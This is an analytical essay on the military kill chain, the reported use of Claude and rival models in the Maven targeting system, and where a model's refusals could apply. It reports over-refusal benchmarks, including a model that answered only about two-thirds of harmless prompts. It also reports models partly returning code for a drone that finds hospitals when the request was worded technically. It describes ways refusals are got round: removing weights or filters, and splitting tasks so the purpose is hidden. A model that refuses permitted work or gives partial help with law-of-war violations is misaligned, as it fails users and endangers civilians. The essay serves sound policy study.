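# Where in the Military Kill Chain a General AI Model Should Refuse

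## What are the stages of the kill chain, and what is decided at each?

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, decides to attack it, strikes it and judges the result. Most of the work happens at desks, where people read intercepted messages, compare photographs, fill in files, check rules and brief commanders. General AI models are now good at much of this work and can help at every step towards a strike, from translating a telephone call to drafting the order to fire. To choose the step at which a model should refuse, its maker needs to know what the steps are and what people decide at each one.

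A general model is an AI model trained for many tasks, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok. The same model can summarise a contract or a surveillance log. A decision-support system is software that gives information or recommendations to people who decide on the use of force. It can be as simple as a map with markers or as large as the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-assisted targeting platform. Engineers can build a general model into a decision-support system so that officers can ask it questions about their data. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and engages targets without a person intervening.

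Armed forces write down how they choose targets, and the United States has published its methods in detail. The main source here is the 2018 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*. Web access to the current text requires a military access card, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy* (March 2025). The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still covers the same phases, lists and steps over ten training days.

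In American usage, a target is an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that the military is considering for attack or some other action. It may be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual. NATO's definition, in the 2021 edition of *AJP-3.9*, is wider and covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use a lethal or non-lethal capability. The United States reserved the right to keep to its own doctrine. The American definition emphasises function, which is often the hardest thing to establish about a building.

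### The six steps

The short form of the kill chain has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

Finding means detecting something that might be a target. Staff then classify it. It may match a target they have already planned for, be a new one that needs quick action, or be one that can wait for slower planning. If it is not a target, they discard it or, if it has protected status, record it as something not to strike. If they cannot tell, they keep looking.

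To fix a potential target is to locate it precisely enough for a weapon and positively identify it from observers' reports and sensor data. Staff also estimate how long it will stay within reach. To track it is to keep watching it until the attack has had its effect. If it is lost, it must usually be fixed again, and sometimes found again.

The decision whether to attack comes at the step called "target." Staff check the proposed attack against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a command's own orders on when its units may use force. They choose a weapon, clear the airspace and estimate collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to people and objects that are not lawful targets. Someone with the authority to do so then approves the attack. The Joint Chiefs say this step can take time because it has so many requirements.

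Engaging means sending the order and carrying it out. The crew must receive and understand the order, and they keep checking the target's identity in case something has changed. Assessing means taking a first look at whether the weapon hit and what it damaged. Staff do not generally recommend a second attack on this evidence alone, but a commander may authorise one after a confirmed miss.

The steps are listed in order partly to make them easier to explain. Several run at once, as the U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) notes, and tracking often continues until assessment is over. Finding, fixing, tracking and assessing mostly require intelligence and surveillance, whereas targeting and engaging require labour, forces and decisions.

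The Joint Chiefs illustrate these steps with a reprinted account of a strike in Afghanistan on 16 September 2003. American staff in the Sami Ghar mountains had used intercepts, informants and imagery to establish their target's pattern of movement. That night intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village, and imagery analysts assessed the likely collateral damage. The crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target, received clearance and fired. The damage assessment recorded eight enemy dead. An unmanned aircraft then detected about 25 Taliban fighters leaving down a narrow valley, and staff began a new chain by using the sighting to plan further attacks.

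### The cycle around the steps

The six steps belong to the fifth phase of a longer process, the joint targeting cycle. In the first phase, the joint force commander, who leads forces from more than one service, sets objectives and issues guidance on which targets matter most, what counts as adequate identification and who may approve what. In the second, analysts develop and prioritize possible targets. In the third, capabilities analysis, specialists match weapons and other means to each target and estimate the effects. The fourth phase is the commander's decision and the assignment of forces. In the fifth, units plan and carry out their missions, and the sixth is combat assessment. In practice, the phases overlap.

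A target can go through this cycle by deliberate or dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting is for targets that staff know about early enough to include in a plan. The attack may be scheduled for a set time, or prepared and kept "on call" with no set time. Dynamic targeting is for targets that are identified too late for the plan, or that planners knew about but did not select. It usually concerns the current 24 hours. Either kind of target can be fixed or mobile. Planners can schedule an attack on a mobile radar, and a warehouse first noticed this morning may be a dynamic target. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to base the distinction on whether a target moves, as officers sometimes do.

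On paper, at least, the U.S. Army still requires confirmation, verification, validation and authorisation for a dynamic target, but in less time. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general rigour for deliberate and dynamic targets, but accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target when they attack it. They consider a target file finished when it holds enough intelligence to support the operational and legal requirements. That test is sensible, but it leaves a good deal to the judgement of the person applying it.

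### A missile store near a clinic

An invented case makes the deliberate route easier to follow. Suppose analysts suspect that a warehouse at the edge of a town holds ballistic missiles, and a clinic stands eighty metres away. The lists used in this case are those of the Joint Chiefs.

The analysts begin by treating the enemy's missile force as a system and asking what it needs in order to work: launchers, resupply vehicles, fuel stores, shelters, command links and roads. Satellite photographs show long trucks arriving at the warehouse after dark, and a man in an intercepted call mentions "the crates". An analyst now submits the warehouse as a target development nomination and opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages for the intelligence, planning and legal material on it. The nomination means only that someone thinks the warehouse is worth more work, and it commits nobody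 to anything.

That work includes asking how much the enemy's missile force depends on the building, how fast the enemy could replace it and how easily the contents could move elsewhere. When the folder meets the command's standards, the warehouse goes on the candidate target list, which holds targets that have not yet been validated.

The next stage, vetting, is optional. A commander may ask the intelligence agencies to examine a target that is at high risk of being mischaracterised, or that may have both civilian and military uses. A warehouse with crates in it is a good candidate. The Joint Chiefs do not want every target vetted, because the agencies lack the capacity. An unfavourable answer does not bind the commander. Vetting is meant to make the uncertainty clear, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

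Validation is compulsory. A board or similar body checks that attacking the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the rules of engagement and the law of war, which requires distinction, proportionality and precaution. The warehouse goes on the joint target list if it passes without conditions, and on the restricted target list if it passes with them. The folder records any conditions, which here might be a ban on cluster munitions and a requirement to attack at night, when the clinic is shut. Anyone who wants to go beyond the conditions must go back to the headquarters that imposed them.

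The clinic is listed separately, on the no-strike list, which names things that a force must protect from the effects of its operations. The Joint Chiefs stress that this is not a target list, since nothing on it is a target. Typical entries are hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war. Some are there because attacking them may be unlawful, others because an attack would damage relations with a friendly government or the local population. Attacking a listed site therefore violates orders but is not always a crime. A site's absence from the list does not make it open to attack, since a clinic that opened last month may not be listed yet. The clinic's entry does not rule out a strike on the warehouse, but anyone planning one has to account for possible collateral damage to the clinic.

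The warehouse is now a valid target, but nobody has yet proposed when to attack it. One of the components, such as the air force contingent, does this by putting it on a target nomination list for a set period. Staff merge these lists into a draft of the joint integrated prioritised target list. There are often more targets than aircraft, so they draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. The line is an estimate, so some targets above it may never be attacked, and some below it may be if circumstances change.

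Meanwhile, specialists work out which weapon, with which fuse and from which angle, would destroy the missiles, and what it would do to the clinic. The Joint Chiefs caution that an estimate made for one set of conditions may mislead in another, even where the difference looks small, and that a casualty figure alone is not enough to decide whether to strike. If the expected harm exceeds limits set for the theatre, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

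Suppose there is a second missile store, in the desert, and destroying either store would give roughly the same advantage. Under a passage in NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), planners should choose the one with less risk of collateral damage. The United States declined to endorse that wording, but acknowledged a duty under the law of war to minimise the risk.

The commander then approves, rejects or changes the list. Before attacking any target on it, the commander should also consider what intelligence would be lost, because telephone calls from the warehouse, for example, can't be intercepted once it is destroyed. Once the list and the plan are approved, staff issue the orders, and in the fifth phase the warehouse is one of the targets assigned to a squadron.

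### Five stages

This is more detail than is necessary for an argument about refusals. Most of it can be grouped into five stages, which match the doctrine as follows.

| Stage | In the joint targeting cycle | In the six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Collection and fusion | Intelligence work feeding every phase | Find, fix, track |
| Nomination | Target development nomination, candidate list, target nomination list, draft prioritised list | The point in "find" where staff name a potential target |
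| Approval | Vetting, validation, damage estimates, the commander's decision | Target |
| Engagement | Mission planning and force execution | Engage |
| Combat assessment | Combat assessment | Assess |

Collection and fusion means gathering sensor data, intercepts and documents and combining them into one picture. Collection managers decide where to point the sensors, and analysts decide which reports concern the same person or place. Analysts combine sources because each has gaps. The U.S. Army notes, in discussing the hunt for individual insurgents, that an intercept can locate someone and airborne video can follow them without revealing who they are, while an informant may know what someone intends but not exactly where they are. Analysts fill these gaps by inference, which may be wrong. The man who spoke of crates may have meant a different warehouse, or two reports that seem to confirm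 each other may come from one informant. Such errors are hard to see afterwards because the people who receive the combined picture don't see the separate reports behind it.

At nomination, someone proposes a particular building or person as a target. Intelligence analysts and targeteers, the specialists who build target files, do most of the work, and component commanders submit the names. The typical mistake is to misjudge the target's function, for example by taking a warehouse of irrigation pipe for a weapons store. Analysts can photograph the warehouse's roof and measure its walls, but the U.S. Air Force warns that a target's function usually cannot be observed directly, and that reaching a plausible conclusion about it can involve speculation. A less noticed mistake is to leave a target out. If nobody nominates a weapons store in the desert, the commander will never weigh it against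 one beside a clinic.

Approval involves two separate judgements. Validation settles whether the warehouse is a permissible target that fits the commander's aims. The decision on the prioritised list settles whether to attack it in this period, with these forces and these expected losses. The joint force commander is ultimately responsible for both and may delegate either. Military lawyers advise but do not decide. People at this stage can misjudge the balance between the military gain and the danger to the clinic. They can also weigh the two correctly but rely on false information, because the target folder was compiled during collection and nomination. There is also some pressure not to change a list once it exists. The Joint Chiefs remind commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target may make a whole list ineffective.

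Engagement is the use of the weapon, including the final decision to release it. A commander or controller gives the order, and a pilot, gunner or drone operator carries it out. They may hit the wrong building, or the right one at the wrong time, such as when patients are queuing outside because the clinic is open late. This is the last chance to notice an earlier mistake and stop, but the crew will notice only what they can see from where they are. For example, an aircrew can confirm that it is looking at the right warehouse without learning what is inside.

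In combat assessment, which follows the strike, analysts judge what the weapon hit, who was harmed and whether to recommend another attack. Their judgments inform the next decision to use force. If the bomb hits the warehouse and nothing further explodes, an analyst who trusts the target folder may conclude that the missiles survived and recommend a second strike, when it is more likely that there were never any missiles there. An analyst who assumes that anyone in a missile store was a fighter will count dead civilians as fighters, which hides the error.

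The doctrine uses "nomination" at two points: when an analyst first puts the warehouse forward for development, and when a component proposes it for attack in a given period. The Joint Targeting School uses the verb at a third point, when students nominate targets to the joint and restricted lists. The stage called nomination here covers all three. Validation falls between the first and the last, so the warehouse goes from nomination to validation, back to nomination and then to the commander. A request to "draft a nomination" could therefore concern a building that nobody has checked against the law or one that has already passed that check.

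In dynamic targeting, even this order may be hard to make out. For example, a launcher might drive out of the warehouse at dawn while an armed drone is overhead. The commander has already classed launchers as time-sensitive targets, which call for an immediate response, and decided who may approve an attack on them. The Joint Chiefs accept that finding and fixing may then be almost simultaneous, and that coordination and approval may be much shorter. One aircraft can perform all six steps. Nomination may just be somebody saying "that's a launcher", and approval a quick check against guidance written days before. The whole sequence may take minutes, with the same few people making most of the decisions. If one of them asks a model what the vehicle at the gate is, the question belongs to collection and fusion, but the answer may also serve as the nomination and as the main basis for approval.

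## What do general models do along the chain today?

American officers can already ask a general model that kind of question. The Maven Smart System has included one since late 2024, and officers used the two together in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Accounts of what the model did in the war differ, partly because Maven contains several kinds of AI and many reports don't distinguish between them.

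### The parts of Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to fighting units. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which makes software for combining large stores of data, took over and is now the main contractor for the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project. The Washington think tank CSIS gives the fullest public description of the platform in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on Palantir's unpublished documentation.

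Maven's oldest component is computer vision. Engineers train these models for narrow tasks, such as detecting vehicles in satellite images or drone video, and the software draws a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts then check the labels. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven is right about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are at least two years old, and the software has probably improved since.

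A data platform combines drone video, radar, intercepts and documents on a single map. Analysts once had to carry printouts between terminals. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it.

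Another algorithm matches weapons to targets by ranking the aircraft or other forces that could carry out a strike. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, picks one, and can order the attack and watch the result on the same screen.

Maven's general model is a large language model, which works mainly with text. It runs through Palantir software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can ask questions about documents they have uploaded, set up assistants with access to their command's information, and build new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and identify patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, or proposals for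 carrying out an operation.

In the example of the warehouse near the clinic, computer vision would label the trucks, and the platform would show the intercepted call beside the photographs. An analyst could then ask the language model whether the trucks tend to arrive on nights when the man makes calls. A yes may persuade the analyst to nominate the building.

### What the language model did

CSIS reports that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and that Claude supplied all of Maven's language-model functions up to the spring of 2026. Reports of a language model in Maven during the first weeks of the Iran war are therefore about Claude.

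The most specific claim comes from The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic*. Two anonymous people familiar with the system told the Post that while the military was planning the strikes, Maven "powered by Claude" suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. One of them said the AI tools also evaluate strikes afterwards.

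Both of those statements are about Maven and Claude together. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* separates them and describes a smaller role for Claude. Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model, and Defense One concludes that Claude "appears to be an add-on". It also reports the view of Shashank Joshi of The Economist that Claude helps to coordinate the other modules rather than recommending targets directly. The two accounts are compatible if the coordinates came from sensors and existing target files, and Claude retrieved, sorted and summarised the entries. This is plausible, but nobody with direct knowledge has publicly confirmed it. Even this smaller role would be part of nomination, because the order of a list affects which targets fall above the cut line.

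Other reports are harder to weigh. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders using Maven with Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them. Klare adds that the combined system can review damage reports after an attack and produce new lists within minutes, but gives no source for the passage.

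The Guardian reported that Maven recommends weapons, taking account of stockpiles and each weapon's past performance against similar targets, and that it uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* repeats both claims but attributes these functions to Palantir's system and does not say that Claude performs them. Weapon recommendations could come from the matching algorithm alone. The legal function is less clear, since "automated reasoning" might mean a language model comparing a target folder with the rules of engagement, or a much simpler check against the no-strike list. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also mentions reports of AI legal evaluations but does not explain how they work or whether military lawyers rely on them.

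Officials have said less on the record. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven combined the sources into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike and generated courses of action. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, said that AI tools help staff sift data in seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Cooper added that humans would always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot". Neither official mentioned Claude in the remarks quoted. The Defense Department declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether it was using Claude in Iran.

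US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January 2026, and the Post reports that they used Claude in the raid. CSIS mentions reports that they used it through an unspecified Palantir system. Neither says what Claude was used for, so the raid cannot go on the stage map.

The other reported uses fit the stages as follows.

| Stage | Reported use | Attributed to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
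| Collection and fusion | Assessing intelligence, finding patterns in detections | Claude, or language models in general | Press reports and a named former official |
| Nomination | Suggesting, locating and ranking targets | Maven with Claude | Two anonymous sources |
| Approval | Courses of action | Maven, and language models in general | A named official and a named former official |
| Approval | Weapon recommendations, legal evaluation | Maven as a whole | A newspaper report |
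| Engagement | None | | |
| Combat assessment | Evaluating strikes | AI tools in Maven | One anonymous source |

A 2023 Palantir demonstration comes closest to showing a general model used at the engagement stage. In it, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives proposed courses of action and moves parts of the plan forward in the same window. Palantir was illustrating planned functions, and a person took each step.

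When an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in June about the missile strike on a school in Minab, he said the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He also said that a human makes the final decision (The Next Web, 2026). The military's own records may not show how the models were used either. When Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, asked about a man who died in the American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson replied that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Those strikes took place before Claude was part of Maven. If record-keeping has not changed since, perhaps nobody can say which targets in Iran a language model helped to choose.

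### Speed and volume

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. CSIS calls that ten times what was possible before Maven. Klare reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The total includes over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 in Iran's industrial base.

The 13,000 are targets struck, whereas the Post's "hundreds" are targets Maven suggested. Even if American forces had attacked all of those hundreds, those targets would make up less than a tenth of the 13,000. The comparison is rough, because the Post was describing the planning before the war and Maven may have suggested many more targets later. No official figures exist for how many targets Maven proposed, how many of them staff rejected, or how many were struck. Joshi describes an intelligence directorate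 that builds a database of thousands of possible targets for commanders to draw on. A high strike count can therefore depend as much on files that analysts compiled earlier, and on the number of aircraft and missiles available, as on fast software.

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system and units fired at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022, two years before Claude was added to Maven, so the saving must have come from computer vision, easier access to data and digital workflows, not from language models.

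Probasco also reports that the Army hopes firing units will one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. That is one every 3.6 seconds. If a cell of 20 people split the work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

There is one estimate for language models themselves. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson, for the book *Project Maven*, that these models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the figure without saying which part of the work the official had in mind or how it was measured. The figure may well be right, but it is one insider's impression.

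Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours with AI. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, also reports Sankar's denial that AI picks the targets. Palantir sells the software, and Sankar's figures don't separate the language model's contribution from that of the rest of the software. Four hours for 1,000 strikes leaves about 14 seconds for each, which is too little time to examine a target folder. If the figures are right, either other people have already checked the targets or the planner works without that check.

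None of these figures measures accuracy. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the US military's early experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that they reduced civilian harm.

### From Claude to its rivals

Hours before the first strikes on Iran, the Trump administration announced that it would remove Claude from government systems, because Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had six months to find a replacement and kept using Claude in the meantime. Insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) in March that Claude was far better for warfare than its rivals, which might need months to come close.

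Officials and news outlets disagree about when the change was complete. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on 8 June that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports Michael's estimate that the move was about 90% complete across classified systems, with the rest due by the end of the month.

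Then, on 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Prensa Libre's version of the report, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), names Maven as the system through which the department had used Claude. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) writes in a summary of the same report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, that the Pentagon missed its end-of-August deadline by about two months, although 5 October was only five weeks after that deadline.

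Most of this is consistent if Maven changed models in early summer and other classified systems did so by the start of October. Claude would then have been Maven's language model throughout the first 38 days of the Iran war.

Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. This contradicts what insiders told Axios in March, but the rival models had improved since then. Michael was also defending his side of a dispute with Anthropic. Neither account cites a test on targeting work.

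According to Sankar, the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which users can run on their own computers. The people who build an application choose its model, and they may be able to switch to another if one refuses a task.

Maven is growing. Palantir says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS infers from that rate, and from a reported 20,000 users in May 2025, that there would be roughly 80,000 a year later. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's leadership ordered Maven to become a formal programme with its own stable funding by the end of September 2026. All the combatant commands use Maven for intelligence and operations, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports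 that the department is adding logistics, readiness and budget data. Much of a general model's use in Maven may therefore be for work such as counting spare parts.

There is much less evidence about general models in other countries' kill chains. NATO signed a contract with Palantir in 2025 and has its own version of Maven. Stanley said in September that the Pentagon was also working on AI with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and a few other NATO and Asian allies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Ukraine's Delta system, Israel's targeting systems, and Chinese experiments with tactical and strategic decision support, but do not say that any uses a general model. Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that a human operator always makes the final decision to strike.

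## What is a refusal, and can a model tell which stage it is serving?

A model refuses when it declines to do a task that a user has requested. For example, an analyst might ask Maven's language model to rank a list of sites, and the model might reply that it can't help. Developers train their models to refuse, but they can also limit a model's use in other ways, some of which don't involve the model declining anything. All of these limits, including trained refusals, are called developer restrictions.

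### Seven layers

| Layer | What it can observe | Who can change it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The text and files in the current task | The maker, or anyone who holds the model's weights | The wording hides the purpose, or harmless wording sets it off |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Messages and answers as they pass | Whoever runs the servers | They catch topics and miss purposes |
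| Usage policy | Nothing | The maker | Nobody enforces it |
| Contract | What the customer discloses | Both parties, by agreement | The parties read a term differently, or the maker never hears of a breach |
| Deployment | Where the model runs and what it connects to | The maker, and the firms that build the connections | People or software carry the output somewhere the model cannot run |
| Staff with clearance | The projects they work on | The maker, which picks them, and the government, which clears them | There are too few of them, or they adopt the customer's aims |
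| Monitoring | Whatever records reach the maker | Whoever controls the network | No records leave a classified network |

Models don't always follow the rules they are trained on, including rules about when to refuse. OpenAI tested how well its models follow the Model Spec, its published rules for their behaviour, and found compliance rates from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. *SpecEval* (2025) reports consistent gaps between the behaviour of 16 models and the guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those rules also cover subjects such as tone and honesty, so models might follow a rule about targeting more or less closely than the average. Users who have a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also remove its refusals, as they can with open-weight models such as Nemotron.

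Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put military questions to public models, and some of Anthropic's and Nvidia's returned blank replies. The researchers attribute most of these to filters, which they note are much easier to change or remove than a model's trained behaviour.

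A usage policy or a contract can be enforced only if somebody finds out about a breach. The customer can also use the contract to bargain over the other layers. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a Pentagon document asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", a phrase OpenAI says it rejected.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) relies heavily on how the models are deployed. The company's models run only in the cloud, behind filters that it operates, and never on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI argues that they therefore cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need a model on board. The argument holds for a weapon that has to work without a data link, but a weapon with a link could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre. The location of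 the servers also makes no difference to desk work such as nominating targets.

OpenAI also has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances working alongside the military. They are well placed to learn what a tool is for, but part of their job is to make it work. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher quoted in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), describes company engineers as "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance and targeting.

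Monitoring varies most between companies. OpenAI says its arrangement lets it check independently whether the military is respecting OpenAI's limits. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it had no visibility into Claude, and no "kill switch", once the Pentagon had deployed it. According to Newsday (2026), the filing was meant to rebut the government's claim that Anthropic is a supply chain risk. The company therefore had a reason to stress how little control it has, although Amodei admitted much the same in June.

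### The same request at three stages

If the maker cannot see how people use its model, limiting that use depends mostly on the model's trained refusal, which can respond only to the text that reaches the model. Another firm usually decides what that text is. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists the routes by which language models entered American defence systems: Claude through Amazon and Palantir, GPT-4o through Microsoft, and a version of Meta's Llama through Scale AI, which had adapted it for planning. An application built by one of these firms may split a job into dozens of small requests and send each without the heading that would explain it.

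Suppose a model receives twelve sets of coordinates, a week of vehicle counts and the instruction "Rank these sites by activity." An aid agency might want the ranking to find where displaced people are gathering. A targeteer might want to nominate the busiest site as a target. An analyst doing combat assessment might want to know whether the enemy is still using a depot bombed on Monday. The data and the correct answer are the same in all three cases, so even a model that reads the request skillfully cannot tell which purpose it is serving.

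The warehouse near the clinic provides a request for each stage from collection to engagement.

The request "Translate this call and list the places the speakers mention" belongs to the collection and fusion stages. To apply a rule against helping with nomination, the model would need to know whether anyone will later propose one of those places as a target. The analyst who types the request may not know either. The translation could sit in a database for six months before a targeteer finds it, so its later use may not have been decided when the model receives the request.

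At nomination, a targeteer preparing a target folder might write, "Summarise what this building does, using the attached reports." The model can easily recognise the stage if it receives the whole form, with "target development nomination" at the top. But if the application sends only the reports and a word limit, the request looks the same as one for an entry on the no-strike list, which also has to describe what a building does. Refusing both would make it harder to protect buildings on that list, such as clinics.

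At the approval stage, a request might be "Compare this plan with the attached rules and list any conflicts." The plan gives the model plenty of clues to the stage, since it names a weapon and estimates casualties. But the model cannot tell how people will use its answer. A military lawyer may want a second check on work already done, or a hurried commander may want a substitute for the lawyer. A training exercise would also use much the same documents. So even a model that identifies the stage correctly may not know whether refusing would remove a safeguard or prevent a bad shortcut.

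An engagement request could be as short as "Send 0417 to the unit for 0230." The model would need to determine whether 0417 is a target, a delivery or a weather report, whether a commander has approved the strike, and whether a person or a weapon will receive the message. The wording gives little indication of any of this. The model's connections are more informative, because it can send an order to a firing unit only if somebody has linked it to the system that carries such orders. Its maker can forbid that link in advance, so engagement is the easiest of the four stages to restrict by controlling how the model is deployed, even when the request is obscure.

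The application's standing instructions, which come before every request, could specify which stage the model is serving. This would help a lot with a cooperative customer, but the model cannot check that the stated stage is correct.

The rule could also be put outside the model. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) treats a military staff agent's compliance as depending jointly on place, history and content, and checks the agent's actions while it runs. In the warehouse case, such a checker could look up whether the building has passed validation before letting a strike order through, and the model would not have to guess. However, the checker would need access to the target files, so the military or its contractor would probably run it and could switch it off.

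Agents are models that carry out a task over many steps using other software. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) points out that they can decide when to gather more evidence and when to ask a person. An agent assigned to keep a map of missile sites up to date might start by sorting photographs and end by recommending which site to strike. It would see more of the workflow than a model that answers one question, so it would be more likely to notice the change of stage. But when the stage changed, it would not receive a new request that it could refuse.

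### What the benchmarks measure

Published refusal rates for military questions range from near zero to nearly 100%. The high figures come from FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models. They asked US Army veterans to write questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model would probably refuse, then put the resulting 221 questions to 31 public models and 3 military ones. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2% and GPT 5.2 refused 95.2%. Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4 both refused 45.1%, and DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8%, the lowest rate among the public models. One of EdgeRunner's own models, adapted from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused 96.7%, against 97.0% for the original, so training on military material had evidently done very little to reduce its refusals.

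At the other extreme, most of the 21 models tested in *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) refused none of its 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most, at 1.7%. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3%, and two others refused 1.1% each.

The studies' designs explain most of the gap. The veterans chose questions because models were likely to refuse them, so the 98.2% refusal rate does not estimate how often models refuse soldiers in normal work. Johns and colleagues reviewed their questions by hand and removed violent content so that keywords would not trigger refusals. They also asked for a different kind of answer. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians and asks which legal constraint applies. The model only has to pick A, B or C, and its answer does not help anyone carry out the attack.

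Two models appear in both tests. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions and none of the multiple-choice ones. DeepSeek R1 was the public model least likely to refuse the veterans' questions and the second most likely to refuse those from Johns and colleagues. A model's refusal rate therefore means little without the questions used to measure it.

Some of the few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* were on questions about weapons control, where terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger the models' safety training. This is a bad sign for a rule that depends on the stage, because people use these terms when they teach, plan, review and investigate, as well as when they fire.

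*From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested whether eight models would refuse to help break international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. It used 322 prompts that openly violate customary IHL, such as a request for ways to disguise fighters as civilians. The models refused between 88.8% and 100% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every one, partly because it was cautious in general, and it answered only about 66% of harmless prompts. Adding an instruction that explained the law raised that figure to 94%.

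The models did worse when the prompt described the violation in technical language. When a prompt asked for a drone program that would find hospitals and call a missile-launch function, some models objected but still returned part of the code. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls these refusals encouraging but fragile, with no guarantee that they would last through a longer exchange.

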